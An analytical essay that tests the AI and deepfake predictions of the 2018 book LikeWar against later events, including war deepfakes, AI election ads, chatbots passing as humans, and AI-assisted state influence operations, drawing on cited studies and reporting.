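# What LikeWar predicted about AI propaganda and deepfakes, and what happened

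## What the book predicted in 2018

*LikeWar: The Weaponization of Social Media*, a book about propaganda and conflict on the internet, came out in the United States on 2 October 2018. Two American defence analysts, P. W. Singer and Emerson T. Brooking, wrote it. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, had already written *Wired for War*, about military robots, and had consulted for the US military and intelligence agencies. Brooking had recently been a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and is now director of strategy at the Digital Forensic Research Lab, an Atlantic Council unit that investigates disinformation.

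Singer and Brooking argue in *LikeWar* that social media has become a battlefield where armies, governments, terrorists, politicians and street gangs compete for attention, and that whoever wins there changes what happens offline. They open with the fall of the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014. About 1,500 Islamic State fighters advertised their advance with a hashtag and videos of executions, and most of the roughly 10,000 defenders fled before the fighters arrived. Because the same methods work in elections and wars, Singer and Brooking think the two have begun to merge.

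LikeWar is mostly history and reporting about influence operations, which are organised and usually covert efforts to shape what a population believes, discusses or does. People ran nearly all the operations it describes, with help from simple automated accounts. Its main discussion of artificial intelligence takes up ten of its 273 pages, at the end of chapter 8, under the heading "Robo-Reality Wars". There, the book predicts that "highly intelligent, inscrutable algorithms" will take over from clever humans in fighting information conflicts (p. 256).

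To judge whether *LikeWar* was right, we need to ask separately whether the technology arrived, whether propagandists used it as the book predicted, and whether it changed what people believe. Even if the technology arrived, the other two questions would remain open.

### Neural networks, chatbots and MADCOMs

The forecast rests on one technology, the neural network, which is a program that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by hand. Singer and Brooking describe it, on pages 248 and 249, as millions of artificial neurons, each connected to thousands of others. The strength of the signals a neuron receives determines the strength of the signal it sends on. Engineers arrange the neurons in layers, and each layer works from the output of the one before it. In a network that analyzes pictures, the first layer might detect edges, the next circles and the next faces.

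Training means adjusting the connections until the output is right. In the older, supervised method, people steer the network towards what they want it to find, such as a "car". A network can also be trained without this guidance. In 2012, Google engineers gave a nine-layer network 10 million screenshots from YouTube videos, with no instructions about what was in them, and it became effective at detecting cats.

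A network can also produce new examples of a pattern it has learned, which is the ability that matters for propaganda. A network trained on recordings of a voice can speak new sentences in that voice, and one trained on photographs can create a face that belongs to no real person. *LikeWar* calls the results "deep fakes". The term, usually spelled "deepfakes", means audio, images or video that a neural network has made or altered to show speech or events that never happened.

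Networks can also learn conversation, and the rest of LikeWar's forecast depends on the difference between chatbots that follow a script and those that learn to talk. An ordinary chatbot in 2018, however convincing, worked from a script. When asked about the weather, it searched a database for earlier cases of the same question, then picked the stored reply that best suited what it had on record about the user, such as a name or a country. A MADCOM, short for "machine-driven communications tool", composes each reply afresh, using only the patterns of speech it has learned from millions or billions of conversations.

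That description fits the chatbots that companies have since built on large language models (neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next) better than it fit anything on the market in 2018. LikeWar's own example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Trolls fed it abuse, it began posting racist messages and Holocaust denial, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day. Singer and Brooking concluded on page 252 that such networks are only as good as their inputs and only as moral as their users.

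### The predictions

The forecast also mentions botnets, which are groups of automated social media accounts controlled by one operator, and sockpuppets, which are accounts that people run under invented identities. In 2018, Singer and Brooking thought a careful user could still tell both from real people. They did not list their predictions or propose tests for them, so the tests in the last column are not theirs.

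| Prediction | Page | Stated date | What would count as fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network can approximate a person's voice from a minute of audio, and copy it almost perfectly from a few hours | 253 | None (present tense) | Listeners take a copied voice for the real one |
| Users can conjure a convincing likeness of any scene or person | 254–255 | "Eventually" | Ordinary users get lifelike pictures and video of whatever they describe |
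| Events that never took place appear online with compelling video evidence | 255 | None | Viewers accept video of a wholly invented event as a record of it |
| Users lose all confidence that another account belongs to a human | 255 | "Soon enough" | People in conversation with a machine cannot reliably identify it |
| Botnets hold realistic conversations among their own accounts and push a topic up the rankings unnoticed | 255 | None | An operator does this and moves a platform's list of popular topics |
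| MADCOMs give interviews to unwitting reporters | 255 | None | A news outlet quotes a machine in the belief that it is a person |
| A MADCOM spins a personal narrative for every resident of a country | 255 | None | An operation tailors messages to individuals on a national scale |
| MADCOMs respond first in every crisis and steer the story | 255 | None | Machine-run accounts regularly set the first version of events |
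| Algorithms spread falsehood in far greater volume than in 2018 | 256 | "Tomorrow" | Researchers measure a large rise and can trace it to AI |
| Machines control people by controlling what they see and how they think online | 256 | None | Lasting changes in belief or behaviour across a population, with AI as the cause |
| Every large internet company polices its platform with neural networks, and other networks try to evade them | 257 | "Within a decade" | Both sides rely on AI by October 2028 |

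Only the last prediction has a date. The others use words like "eventually", so missing any particular date wouldn't prove them wrong. In December 2018, Singer came close to giving a second date when Silverberg (2018) asked him, in *The Front Line Moves Online*, what the next ten years would bring. He expected both attackers and defenders to use more AI, and summed up the future as "AI versus AI with humans in the middle". He said the bots that had taken part in the arguments over Brexit and the 2016 US election were the dumb versions.

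LikeWar gives no probabilities for its predictions, and it states some more firmly than others. MADCOMs "may" give interviews, but they "will invariably" be first to respond in a crisis. The prediction that human minds will be taken over depends on an "if". It would therefore be unfair to hold the authors to all of these equally. One prediction is hard to test because a botnet that distorts a platform's rankings without anyone noticing leaves no case to count, and the operations that investigators do find are the ones that went wrong.

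Some of the predictions in the table described technology that already existed. In 2017 the start-up Lyrebird had released an invented conversation between Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, in copies of their voices. One research team had shown that a person at a webcam could control the recorded face of George W. Bush in real time, and another had a neural network that produced a lifelike picture of a volcano from the word "volcano". Video generation was much less advanced. Singer and Brooking could point only to short looping clips of a beach, a baby or a game of golf, so it was a bold step to predict documentary proof of events that never happened. The MADCOM predictions went even further beyond what anyone had demonstrated. Singer and Brooking therefore deserve little credit for predicting copied voices, but more for predicting machines that converse, if those turned out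 as they said.

### What came from Chessen and Ovadya

Matthew Chessen, a US diplomat who worked on technology policy, had set out the MADCOM idea before the book did, in two May 2017 essays for a volume from the US government's Advisory Commission on Public Diplomacy. (Singer and Brooking's endnotes name the first essay, on the psychology of propaganda, but the page numbers they give for the MADCOM idea fit the second, on AI.) Chessen had already described much of what appears on page 255, including a machine that works around the clock and responds to events almost at once, a profile of each target, and messages made to fit that profile. He also argued that speed should matter because people often remember only the first story to circulate, and once they believe it, correcting them is hard.

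The definition of MADCOM changed from one source to the next. In the essays, it could be any automated tool for spreading ideas, and the most common kind was a simple bot that posted on a schedule. By September, Chessen (2017) had restricted the term in *The MADCOM Future* to AI tools used for propaganda. Singer and Brooking limited it to AI chatbots but dropped propaganda from the definition, which is why they can discuss the technology's promise before its misuse.

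Chessen also made more specific predictions than they did. He wrote that within ten years (by 2027), people would be unable to tell whether they were dealing with a human online, and most online speech would be machines talking to machines. He called this "highly probable" and described three ways the decade might go: machine-made manipulation overwhelms public conversation; propagandists and defenders settle into an arms race like the one in computer security; or states tightly restrict information and direct propaganda at their own citizens.

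A footnote to those scenarios lists three factors that would decide between them: how fast the technology develops, whether detection keeps up with imitation, and whether the new tools are worth their cost when propagandists can keep using "dumb" bots and human trolls. Singer and Brooking leave out the third, which I think is the most serious omission in their forecast. They infer what propagandists will do with a MADCOM from what it could do, without considering that the old methods may be good enough.

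Aviv Ovadya, then chief technologist at the University of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility, made a smaller contribution. Singer and Brooking quoted his February 2018 interview with BuzzFeed: "We are so screwed it's beyond what most of us can imagine." The quotation comes right after their list of dangers and sets the tone for the end of the passage, but it doesn't explain how the harm would happen or make a claim that anyone could check.

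### The remedies in chapter 9

Despite this forecast, the book's conclusion, on pages 258 to 273, proposes very little about AI. It opens with an army exercise in Louisiana, where soldiers fight over an invented province with its own invented internet. It then discusses what governments, companies and individuals should do about social media as it stood in 2018, in an information environment that the authors thought was becoming stable.

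Singer and Brooking write that governments should copy the "whole-of-nation" programmes of Finland, Sweden and the Baltic states, which educate the public, track foreign disinformation and protect elections. They say the United States should revive something like the Active Measures Working Group, which brought spies, diplomats and broadcasters together during the Cold War to expose false stories planted by the KGB. They also say schools should teach children to judge what they read online, as a matter of national security.

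LikeWar makes sharper demands of companies, saying they should stop claiming to be neutral, disclose what they know about manipulation on their platforms, and show users the actual falsehoods that targeted them. It complains that Reddit was the only major platform that had kept its known fake Russian accounts where the public could examine them.

The book's main advice for individuals is to read "laterally". This comes from a Stanford study that compared undergraduates, historians with doctorates and professional fact-checkers. The students and historians stayed on the original page and were easily fooled. The fact-checkers left it at once to check other sites, and did better in less time.

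Chapter 9 mentions AI only in passing. It suggests that children might play with image-warping software to learn how it works, and it notes that real terrorists, unlike the ones in the exercise, could manufacture an entire video of an atrocity. LikeWar never asks companies to label synthetic media or to make automated accounts identify themselves. Chessen had gone further a year earlier. He wanted technology companies to build detection tools and switch them on by default, and he wanted the Pentagon to develop its own AI propaganda tools for use in war. Chapter 9 does recommend that companies work out how malicious groups and states might use a new feature before releasing it. That advice doesn't mention AI, but it applies to AI better than anything else in the chapter.

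### Reviews, and Brooking's later view

Many readers probably know the forecast only from the technology site Gizmodo, which ran a shortened version of the AI passage that Singer and Brooking titled *The Machines That Will Fight the Social Media Wars of Tomorrow*. The excerpt stops at the machines' predicted conquest of the human mind. It omits Tay's failure and the chapter's closing paragraphs, from the foot of page 256 onwards, where Singer and Brooking suggest that other machines may be humanity's likely saviour and make their one dated prediction.

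Military reviewers mostly did not dispute the book's AI forecast but criticized other parts of it. Joe Buccino, a US Army officer writing in The Strategy Bridge in 2019, accepted the forecast outright and added a timescale, which the book had not given. He wrote that networks of millions of bots that sound just like real people were "years, not decades" away. He complained that the book had little new information in it, and he preferred Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's *The Fifth Domain* and David Sanger's *The Perfect Weapon* on the future of online manipulation.

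Reviewers' doubts were about the book's claims on war. A reviewer for the Modern War Institute, at the US military academy at West Point, thought it was still an open question whether social media had transformed warfare. The reviewer expected AI to fundamentally change how people collect and analyse information, possibly within the decade, but that is closer to intelligence work than to forged evidence. Swaney (2019), in a review also titled *LikeWar*, recommended the book as a primer but was likewise unconvinced that the nature of war had changed. He did not assess its AI predictions.

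Brooking returned to the subject in 2026, during the American and Israeli war on Iran. According to the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes*, he said the two sides' propaganda drew on different parts of internet culture, but saw both as a new generation of war propaganda that began to form after Hamas's attacks of 7 October 2023. Much of this material is parody or "slop", cheaply made and plainly fake imagery that promotes a view of the world without trying to deceive anyone about the facts. He and Singer described a different danger in 2018, when they wrote that an event "only carries power if people also believe that it happened" (p. 261). Parody can influence even viewers who know that the event it shows didn't happen.

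## Forged video, images and voices in wars and elections

LikeWar predicted forgeries that people would take for the truth. The first well-known attempt at one in a major war came about three and a half years after the book was published, and it failed.

### The Zelensky surrender video, March 2022

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers put a forged video of President Volodymyr Zelensky on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24. He appeared to stand at a lectern and tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms. The hackers also ran the message in the ticker of the channel's live broadcast, and copies of the video spread on Telegram, Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and the Russian network VKontakte.

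The video was a poor forgery. The head was too big for the body and hardly moved, and the voice was deeper than Zelensky's. The Ukrainian government had warned the public two weeks earlier to expect a fake surrender, and Zelensky soon answered with a real video saying the Russians should be the ones to lay down their arms. Facebook and YouTube took the fake down. Nobody has proved who made it, though the message suited Russia.

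There is no record of any Ukrainian unit surrendering because of the fake video. But it was easy to defeat, since it was badly made, its audience had been expecting it, and the man it imitated could contradict it on camera the same day. It therefore tells us little about how well a good forgery would work. The clearest effect that researchers found was that people dismissed genuine footage as fake, which John Twomey and colleagues observed in tweets about deepfakes during the invasion (*Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, 2023).

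### The Slovak recording, September 2023

The next famous case was harder to rebut. On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording appeared online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to be discussing with the journalist Monika Tódová how to rig the vote, including by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said the conversation had never happened, and fact-checkers found signs that it was made with AI. The maker is still unknown.

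The recording came out in the 48 hours before the vote, when Slovak law restricts campaigning and election coverage, so it was difficult to rebut. Meta's rules on manipulated media at the time covered video but not audio. People shared the recording on Facebook and Telegram, and nobody has a reliable count of how many heard it.

Progressive Slovakia won about 18% of the vote and lost to Smer, which won about 23%. Smer's leader, Robert Fico, opposed military aid to Ukraine. Exit polls on election night had put Progressive Slovakia ahead, so some commentators asked whether a deepfake had swung an election for the first time.

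Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued against that reading in *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They pointed to conditions that had made Slovak voters unusually receptive to pro-Russian disinformation well before the recording appeared. In their view, focusing on the deepfake hides those conditions and politicians' role in spreading false stories.

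The polls don't support the claim either, since Smer had led most of them for months. The exit polls are even weaker evidence, because pollsters questioned people who had already voted and so had their chance to hear the recording. If the recording had changed many votes, the exit polls should have shown it. Their error must have come mostly from something else, such as Smer voters declining to answer. The recording may still have changed some votes, but Smer's lead was almost 148,000 votes, and nobody has measured an effect anywhere near that size.

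The case better supports LikeWar's prediction about voices. A copied voice was convincing enough for people to share it as genuine, though by 2023 making such a copy did not take much skill.

### The Iran wars of 2025 and 2026

The Ukrainian and Slovak fakes each attributed invented words to a known politician. LikeWar's bolder prediction was that people would see convincing video of events that never took place, which happened only after video generators improved. Israel and Iran fought for twelve days in June 2025, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A great many fake videos of explosions circulated during both wars.

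One video from the first days of the 2026 war shows a crowd looking up at a high-rise as fire, smoke and debris pour from the top. Users who shared it claimed that Iran had hit a skyscraper in Bahrain. The claim was plausible because Iranian missiles had struck buildings there, but the video was AI-generated. Accounts associated with the Iranian government spread it, along with other material that exaggerated the country's military success. The errors that gave it away are easy to miss on a phone. Two cars on the left are stuck together, and a man's elbow passes through a backpack. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) lists merged vehicles and distorted limbs among the faults that fact-checkers used to identify such clips.

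The government didn't necessarily make the video that government-linked accounts shared, since propagandists can borrow fakes without having any AI skills. In the 2025 war, the state-affiliated Tehran Times posted an aerial view of a ruined city with the caption "Doomsday in Tel Aviv". *The First AI War*, by the Canada-based Iranian fact-checkers at Factnameh, traced it to an Arabic TikTok account that regularly publishes AI fantasies of destruction. The paper also found that an image of a crater, which users presented as the result of an Iranian strike, came from an art account and was older than the war.

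The origin of most of the 2026 fakes is disputed. *Deepfakes on the Front Lines* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, attributes most of them to influence networks linked to Iran's government, but gives no count to support this. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, found many creators making fakes for money. X pays users according to how many people see their posts, and dramatic fakes, such as a burning skyscraper, attract more viewers than cautious reports.

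Governments also published synthetic media under their own names. The European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines* describes a 72-second video on Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's official account in which he urged Iranians, in Farsi, to take to the streets. Netanyahu doesn't speak Farsi, and Spanish fact-checkers found that the audio was AI-generated. Iran's embassy in Austria posted a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag after an attack on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed at least 168 people, many of them children. The picture was made with a Google AI tool. LikeWar didn't discuss the use of forged images to illustrate real atrocities.

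Some of these fakes clearly deceived people who should have been hard to fool. According to the Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR), major Israeli broadcasters aired AI-generated clips as real during both wars. They also aired old videos and, in one case, footage from a flight simulator. Ward's *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media* recounts that Donald Trump said he had called his generals to check after videos appeared to show the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire. The generals could settle the matter at once, but most viewers have no such way to check. LikeWar's prediction that video of a wholly invented event could pass as a record of it has come true.

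### How many fakes, and how many views

Several organisations tried to measure the spread of AI fakes, but they counted different things. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded body, asks its network of fact-checkers each month how many articles they published and how many of those concerned AI-made material. Its figures for the two wars appear in *Israel-Iran War* (2025) and *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026). Thompson (2026) counted unique images and videos for the New York Times in *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*. BBC Verify, in *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation*, and Cyabra, a company that sells disinformation detection, in *The AI Propaganda War* (2026), counted views.

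| Source | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDMO | June 2025 | Fact-checks on all topics that involved AI | 147 of 1,502 (10%) |
| EDMO | March 2026 | Fact-checks on all topics that involved AI | 338 of 1,690 (20%) |
| BBC Verify | June 2025 war | Views of the three most-watched fake videos it found | Over 100 million |
| Thompson | First two weeks of the 2026 war | Unique AI-generated images and videos | Over 110 |
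| Cyabra | First week of the 2026 war | Views of a coordinated pro-Iran campaign | Over 145 million |
| BBC Verify | Early in the 2026 war | Views of the AI-generated fakes it found | Hundreds of millions |

EDMO's figures are the easiest to compare over time, and they show that the AI share doubled in nine months. The war can't be the whole explanation, because the share had already reached the same record level in January 2026, before the fighting began. Fact-checkers also choose what to check, and spectacular AI videos are tempting, so their articles aren't a random sample of the falsehoods online.

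The view counts are much weaker evidence of influence. Someone scrolling past may count as a view, one person may account for many views, and some viewers will have recognised the fake or watched it because it was fake. The campaign Cyabra reported also included material manipulated in other ways, so not all of its 145 million views were of AI-generated content. None of these organisations measured what viewers believed afterwards.

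### Recycled footage and AI fakes

Sceptics have long argued that propagandists don't need deepfakes. They can put a new caption on a picture of a real explosion from another war for free, and it won't contain the errors found in generated images, such as cars stuck together. Chessen partly anticipated this objection in 2017 when he asked whether the new tools would be worth their cost.

The best evidence on the June 2025 war comes from the Israel Internet Association, which analysed 592 fact-checks by 50 organisations in 23 countries. The Jerusalem Post reported that more than 70% of the false content used real material out of context, and about a fifth was AI-made. For example, a 2015 video of a firefighting drill in China was passed off as an Iranian attack on the Haifa oil refineries. Of the AI fakes, 90% served Iran, compared with 72% of all the false content. BBC Verify found that pro-Israeli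 accounts mainly reused old clips of protests in Iran.

Ring, who co-wrote the study, called AI the leading tool for producing and manipulating disinformation in that war, ahead of traditional techniques, in *Ballistic Fakes*, but agreed that most of the misleading content was real footage taken out of context. Some later accounts left out this second point. The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine* reported that generative AI had produced more of the war's misinformation than traditional methods had, which the association's figures contradict.

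Recycled footage remained common in 2026. AFP's *'Narrative war'* (2026) describes pro-Iranian accounts posting old videos to exaggerate the damage from missile strikes. Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict* reports that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found at least 20 widely shared misleading images and videos, and that much of the misinformation was older footage.

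The sceptics were right about the number of false items in 2025, and probably still are, but their position is weaker on reach. EDMO's fact-checkers named AI-generated videos of the war as the most widely spread false content of June 2025, ahead of every recycled clip. Nobody knows whether recycled footage misled more people than AI did, because nobody has added up the views for both kinds across a whole war or tested what viewers concluded.

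Besides its low cost, AI has the advantage that it can supply pictures where there are none. Israel had asked people not to share images of the areas that Iran hit in June 2025, and EDMO suggests that the shortage helped the fakes to circulate. Factnameh saw the reverse in Tehran. When the first explosions came on 13 June, its staff expected the usual old photographs but found none, because residents had filled social media with real ones. The AI fakes appeared within a day, after Iran had fired back, and most showed damage in Israel.

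### What X's Community Notes show

A study by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, covers a longer period by using Community Notes. X's users write these corrections to posts, and X displays one only if raters with differing views find it helpful. X publishes all the notes, including the great majority that it never displays on posts, so researchers can see what users have disputed over several years.

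The study searched the notes for words connected with AI, using a list drawn up with help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. The list included "deepfake", "AI-generated", "synthetic media" and the names of many AI products. Around the US election of November 2024, 1.5% of notes contained such a word. In early 2026 the share stayed around 7–8% for two months, roughly a fivefold rise. Users wrote more than 5,000 of these notes after the Iran war began, the highest level since generative AI became widely available. The rise began before the war, with surges after the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney and after violence connected with immigration enforcement in Minnesota.

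A note that mentions AI is only its writer's opinion and may be wrong. The study warns that some writers were probably calling real footage fake because it was inconvenient. In March 2026, for instance, one of the four most widespread false stories in EDMO's survey was that Netanyahu had died and that Israel's videos of him were AI-generated.

The word list also introduces errors. It contains "bot" and "bots", so it would pick up a complaint that an account is automated, even if the post had nothing to do with synthetic media. It also contains "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", which a writer might mention for other reasons. These errors inflate the percentage in every period, so they can't easily produce a fivefold rise unless they became more common too. Growing suspicion could produce such a rise, because as people hear more about AI fakes they will suspect more videos, including real ones. We can't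 tell from the notes how much of the rise comes from suspicion and how much from growth in the fakes themselves.

Even with those errors, more than nine in ten notes had nothing to do with AI. That fits the sceptics' view that most disputed material is of older kinds. But the study covers only one platform, and it counts notes rather than views, so a fake with 50 million views may count no more than a post that hardly anyone saw.

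### AI advertising in the 2026 US midterms

The sceptics' other main evidence is the 2024 elections, held in dozens of countries. Many commentators had predicted chaos. Brookings concluded that AI-generated content was present but did not derail electoral processes around the world. American campaigns barely used it. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, detected less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads.

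Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. Deck (2026) cites this figure from the journalism institute Poynter in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party were behind 90% of the ads.

Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) explains that its staff found the ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers, and watching for synthetic images themselves. They took spending estimates for each ad from the tracking firm AdImpact. Their total rose from about $20 million in May to just under $80 million in early September and $137 million by 11 October. The total is an undercount of spending on AI ads, because no federal rule requires a disclaimer and good synthetic footage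 is hard to spot. But it also includes ads that aren't deepfakes, since an ad counts in full even if AI only supplied a stock shot of a handshake.

Some of the ads were deepfakes. In the Texas Senate race, the Republican Ken Paxton ran one that showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender. Talarico replied that his opponents were lying about him. A conservative nonprofit also released AI-generated ads against him, according to *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026). *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that more than 70% of the AI videos the Wesleyan project had found by October carried no disclosure.

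Paxton published the ad on his own account, so nobody had to unmask a hidden operator. LikeWar's remedies would have done little against a candidate who openly buys airtime for a forgery.

Talarico won even though he was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election, according to Javaid's NPR report *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), and Republicans lost up and down the ballot. Those results show that AI advertising doesn't win elections by itself, but it may still have had a smaller effect. Talarico might have won by more without the ads, and voters were reacting to much else. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar voters who did and didn't see the ads.

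Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters who know an ad is AI-made may still absorb its false claim, while others may give up on knowing what to believe. If he is right about the first group, disclaimers would help less than their supporters hope.

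## Chatbots posing as people, and whether they persuade

A forged video shows every viewer the same thing and can't reply. Singer and Brooking expected the MADCOM, their chatbot that learns to talk, to hold a conversation and pass for a person throughout. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, four years after their book.

### How a large language model holds a conversation

A large language model takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again. A 200-word reply takes a few hundred rounds.

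The probabilities come from training, in which the network learns to predict each next token in trillions of words from books, websites and forums. At that stage the model can continue any text but is poor at conversation, and may respond to a question with more questions. Companies therefore train it further on sample dialogues and on ratings of its answers. The model receives the whole conversation again each time the user writes, so it can refer back to earlier messages. An operator can also put instructions at the top that the user never sees. If they describe a bored 19-year-old who never uses capital letters, the model writes as such a person might.

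This is very close to the MADCOM. But Tay, the book's example, kept learning from its users after release, which let trolls corrupt it, whereas the connections in most current chatbots stay fixed while people talk to them. Companies also train their models to refuse some requests. LikeWar's remark that such networks are only as moral as their users now best fits the models that anyone can download and retrain. A chatbot also responds only when someone writes to it, so it needs other software to connect it to social media accounts before it can post around the clock, as the book's machines do.

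### Telling a model from a person

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, tested whether chatbots could pass as people in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their 284 participants typed to a person and a machine side by side for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of rounds when it was told to play a young, introverted character who knew internet slang, but in only 36% without the character. They chose ELIZA, a scripted program from the 1960s, in 23%.

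So people in a short conversation can't reliably identify a good model that has been instructed to pass as human. The participants also knew that one of the two was a machine, which social media users aren't told. But they had only five minutes and couldn't look at an account's history or ask to meet. LikeWar predicted that users would soon lose *all* confidence that another account belonged to a human, and the experiment didn't measure that.

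### Seven reporters who did not exist

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two influence operations, one Iranian and one Russian, whose staff used ChatGPT.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, supposedly from Western countries, and offered articles under those names to small and medium-sized outlets. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the US-Iran conflict, write pitches to editors and draft internal reports. Almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook.

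Some of these placements were harder to get than others. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the British-based Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, and has since taken down their author pages. The American site Daily Kos also carried a persona's posts, but in a community section that anyone can join and that staff don't review before publication.

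One of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", called himself an American freelance writer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes screenshots of the transparency information for his accounts, which showed him connecting to X through a "West Asia android app" and placed him in Iran on Instagram. Readers who followed LikeWar's advice to leave the page and check elsewhere would probably have found him out.

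In the book, a MADCOM gives interviews to reporters who take it for a person. This operation invented reporters instead, and people in Iran, using AI, dealt with the editors. No outlet quoted a machine that it believed was human, so the operation doesn't fulfil the prediction as written. But it did get AI-polished prose into the news under invented names, which would serve a propagandist about as well. A case closer to the book's interview comes from marketing. In 2025 the British trade publication Press Gazette investigated a psychologist whom many newspapers and magazines had quoted, found no good evidence that she was real, and suspected that AI had written her answers.

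Propagandists were placing articles by invented freelancers before the Iranians used AI to do it. Russian military intelligence created "Alice Donovan", whose articles the American magazine CounterPunch published in 2016 and 2017, and some of her work was plagiarised. With a language model, propagandists don't need to plagiarise. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI gave the Iranians language authentic enough for legitimate outlets, and that such an operation would have struggled a lot more a few years ago. OpenAI was more struck by how closely both operations resembled those from before AI.

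The same Iranian team also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, but few people liked or answered them. OpenAI rates operations from 1 to 6 by how far they spread beyond their own accounts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports a rating of 4 for the articles and 2 for the comments. The comments failed, although they were much closer than the articles to what LikeWar predicted.

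OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5, the highest rating it has given, and the operation seems to have depended less on AI. It ran a fake think tank in Latin America through an invented woman called Mia Clark. Local researchers wrote most of the think tank's output, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, though they also had it produce some forged leaks and audio scripts.

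In one of those reports, the operators claimed to have posed as an education authority in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one school did. A Polish news site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. NPR notes that the operators elsewhere claimed successes that were not their doing, so their reports are poor evidence of what they achieved. The press coverage in this case was real, but a person could have written the email in ten minutes without AI.

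### GoLaxy's profiles

The most ambitious machine described in LikeWar would create a personal narrative for every resident of a country. The closest thing to a plan for one came to light in August 2025, when researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose work closely aligns with its government's interests.

Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* summarises the documents. GoLaxy appears to mine social media profiles and use generative AI to write content that feels authentic, adapts as events unfold and avoids detection. Its invented personas can tailor their messages to an audience and mimic real people. The company had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 American political figures and thought leaders.

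The documents describe what GoLaxy had built, or wanted readers to think it had built, but there is much less evidence that the company used it. GoLaxy allegedly ran personas before Taiwan's 2024 election and against opponents of Hong Kong's national security law. It denies the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents, which were not public. Three months after the leak, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) wrote in *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the network analysis company Graphika, that they had not yet seen compelling evidence of such a campaign.

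The dates don't quite fit either. The best technology in the documents, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came out in January 2025, a year after Taiwan voted. GoLaxy could not have used it in the alleged operation there.

Even if every page is accurate, a file on a politician doesn't show that anyone sent that politician a tailored message. A few thousand prominent people are also only a small part of the population, though it may be sensible to start with them, because a government that wants to change American policy has little use for a personal narrative for each of 340 million Americans.

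### More slop or better disguises

Graphika found more broadly that AI had made influence operations faster and larger, but not good. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed well-documented campaigns and found bad grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and websites built from templates. CopyCop, a Russian operation, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, and its operators sometimes left their instructions to the AI in the published articles. A very likely Chinese network rewrote reports from the state broadcaster CGTN to hide their origin, but illustrated some of them with pictures that carried the CGTN logo. Judging by public engagement figures, few real people noticed these campaigns.

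*More Sophistication, Less Slop*, by the contractor Two Six Technologies, gives a different picture. The company trained machine learning models to find covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X, and compared 2024, 2025 and 2026. Over that time, the accounts halved their posting and posted more slowly. More of the pro-Russian accounts went silent for a long stretch each day, as a person does when asleep. Pro-Russian accounts also used a median of six languages, up from two, and the share of their original posts with images more than quadrupled.

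These findings conflict less than they seem to. Graphika looked at websites and videos as well as posts, and a propagandist can flood the web with articles while posting less on X. Graphika also studied operations that someone had already exposed, and careless operators are easier to expose. About one in seven of the accounts that Two Six Technologies' models flag isn't covert, and real people stop posting at night to sleep. If that error rate grew between 2024 and 2026, the flagged accounts would look more human without any change in tactics. The company can also say only that AI is "probably" behind the translations, and an account can stop posting at night without AI.

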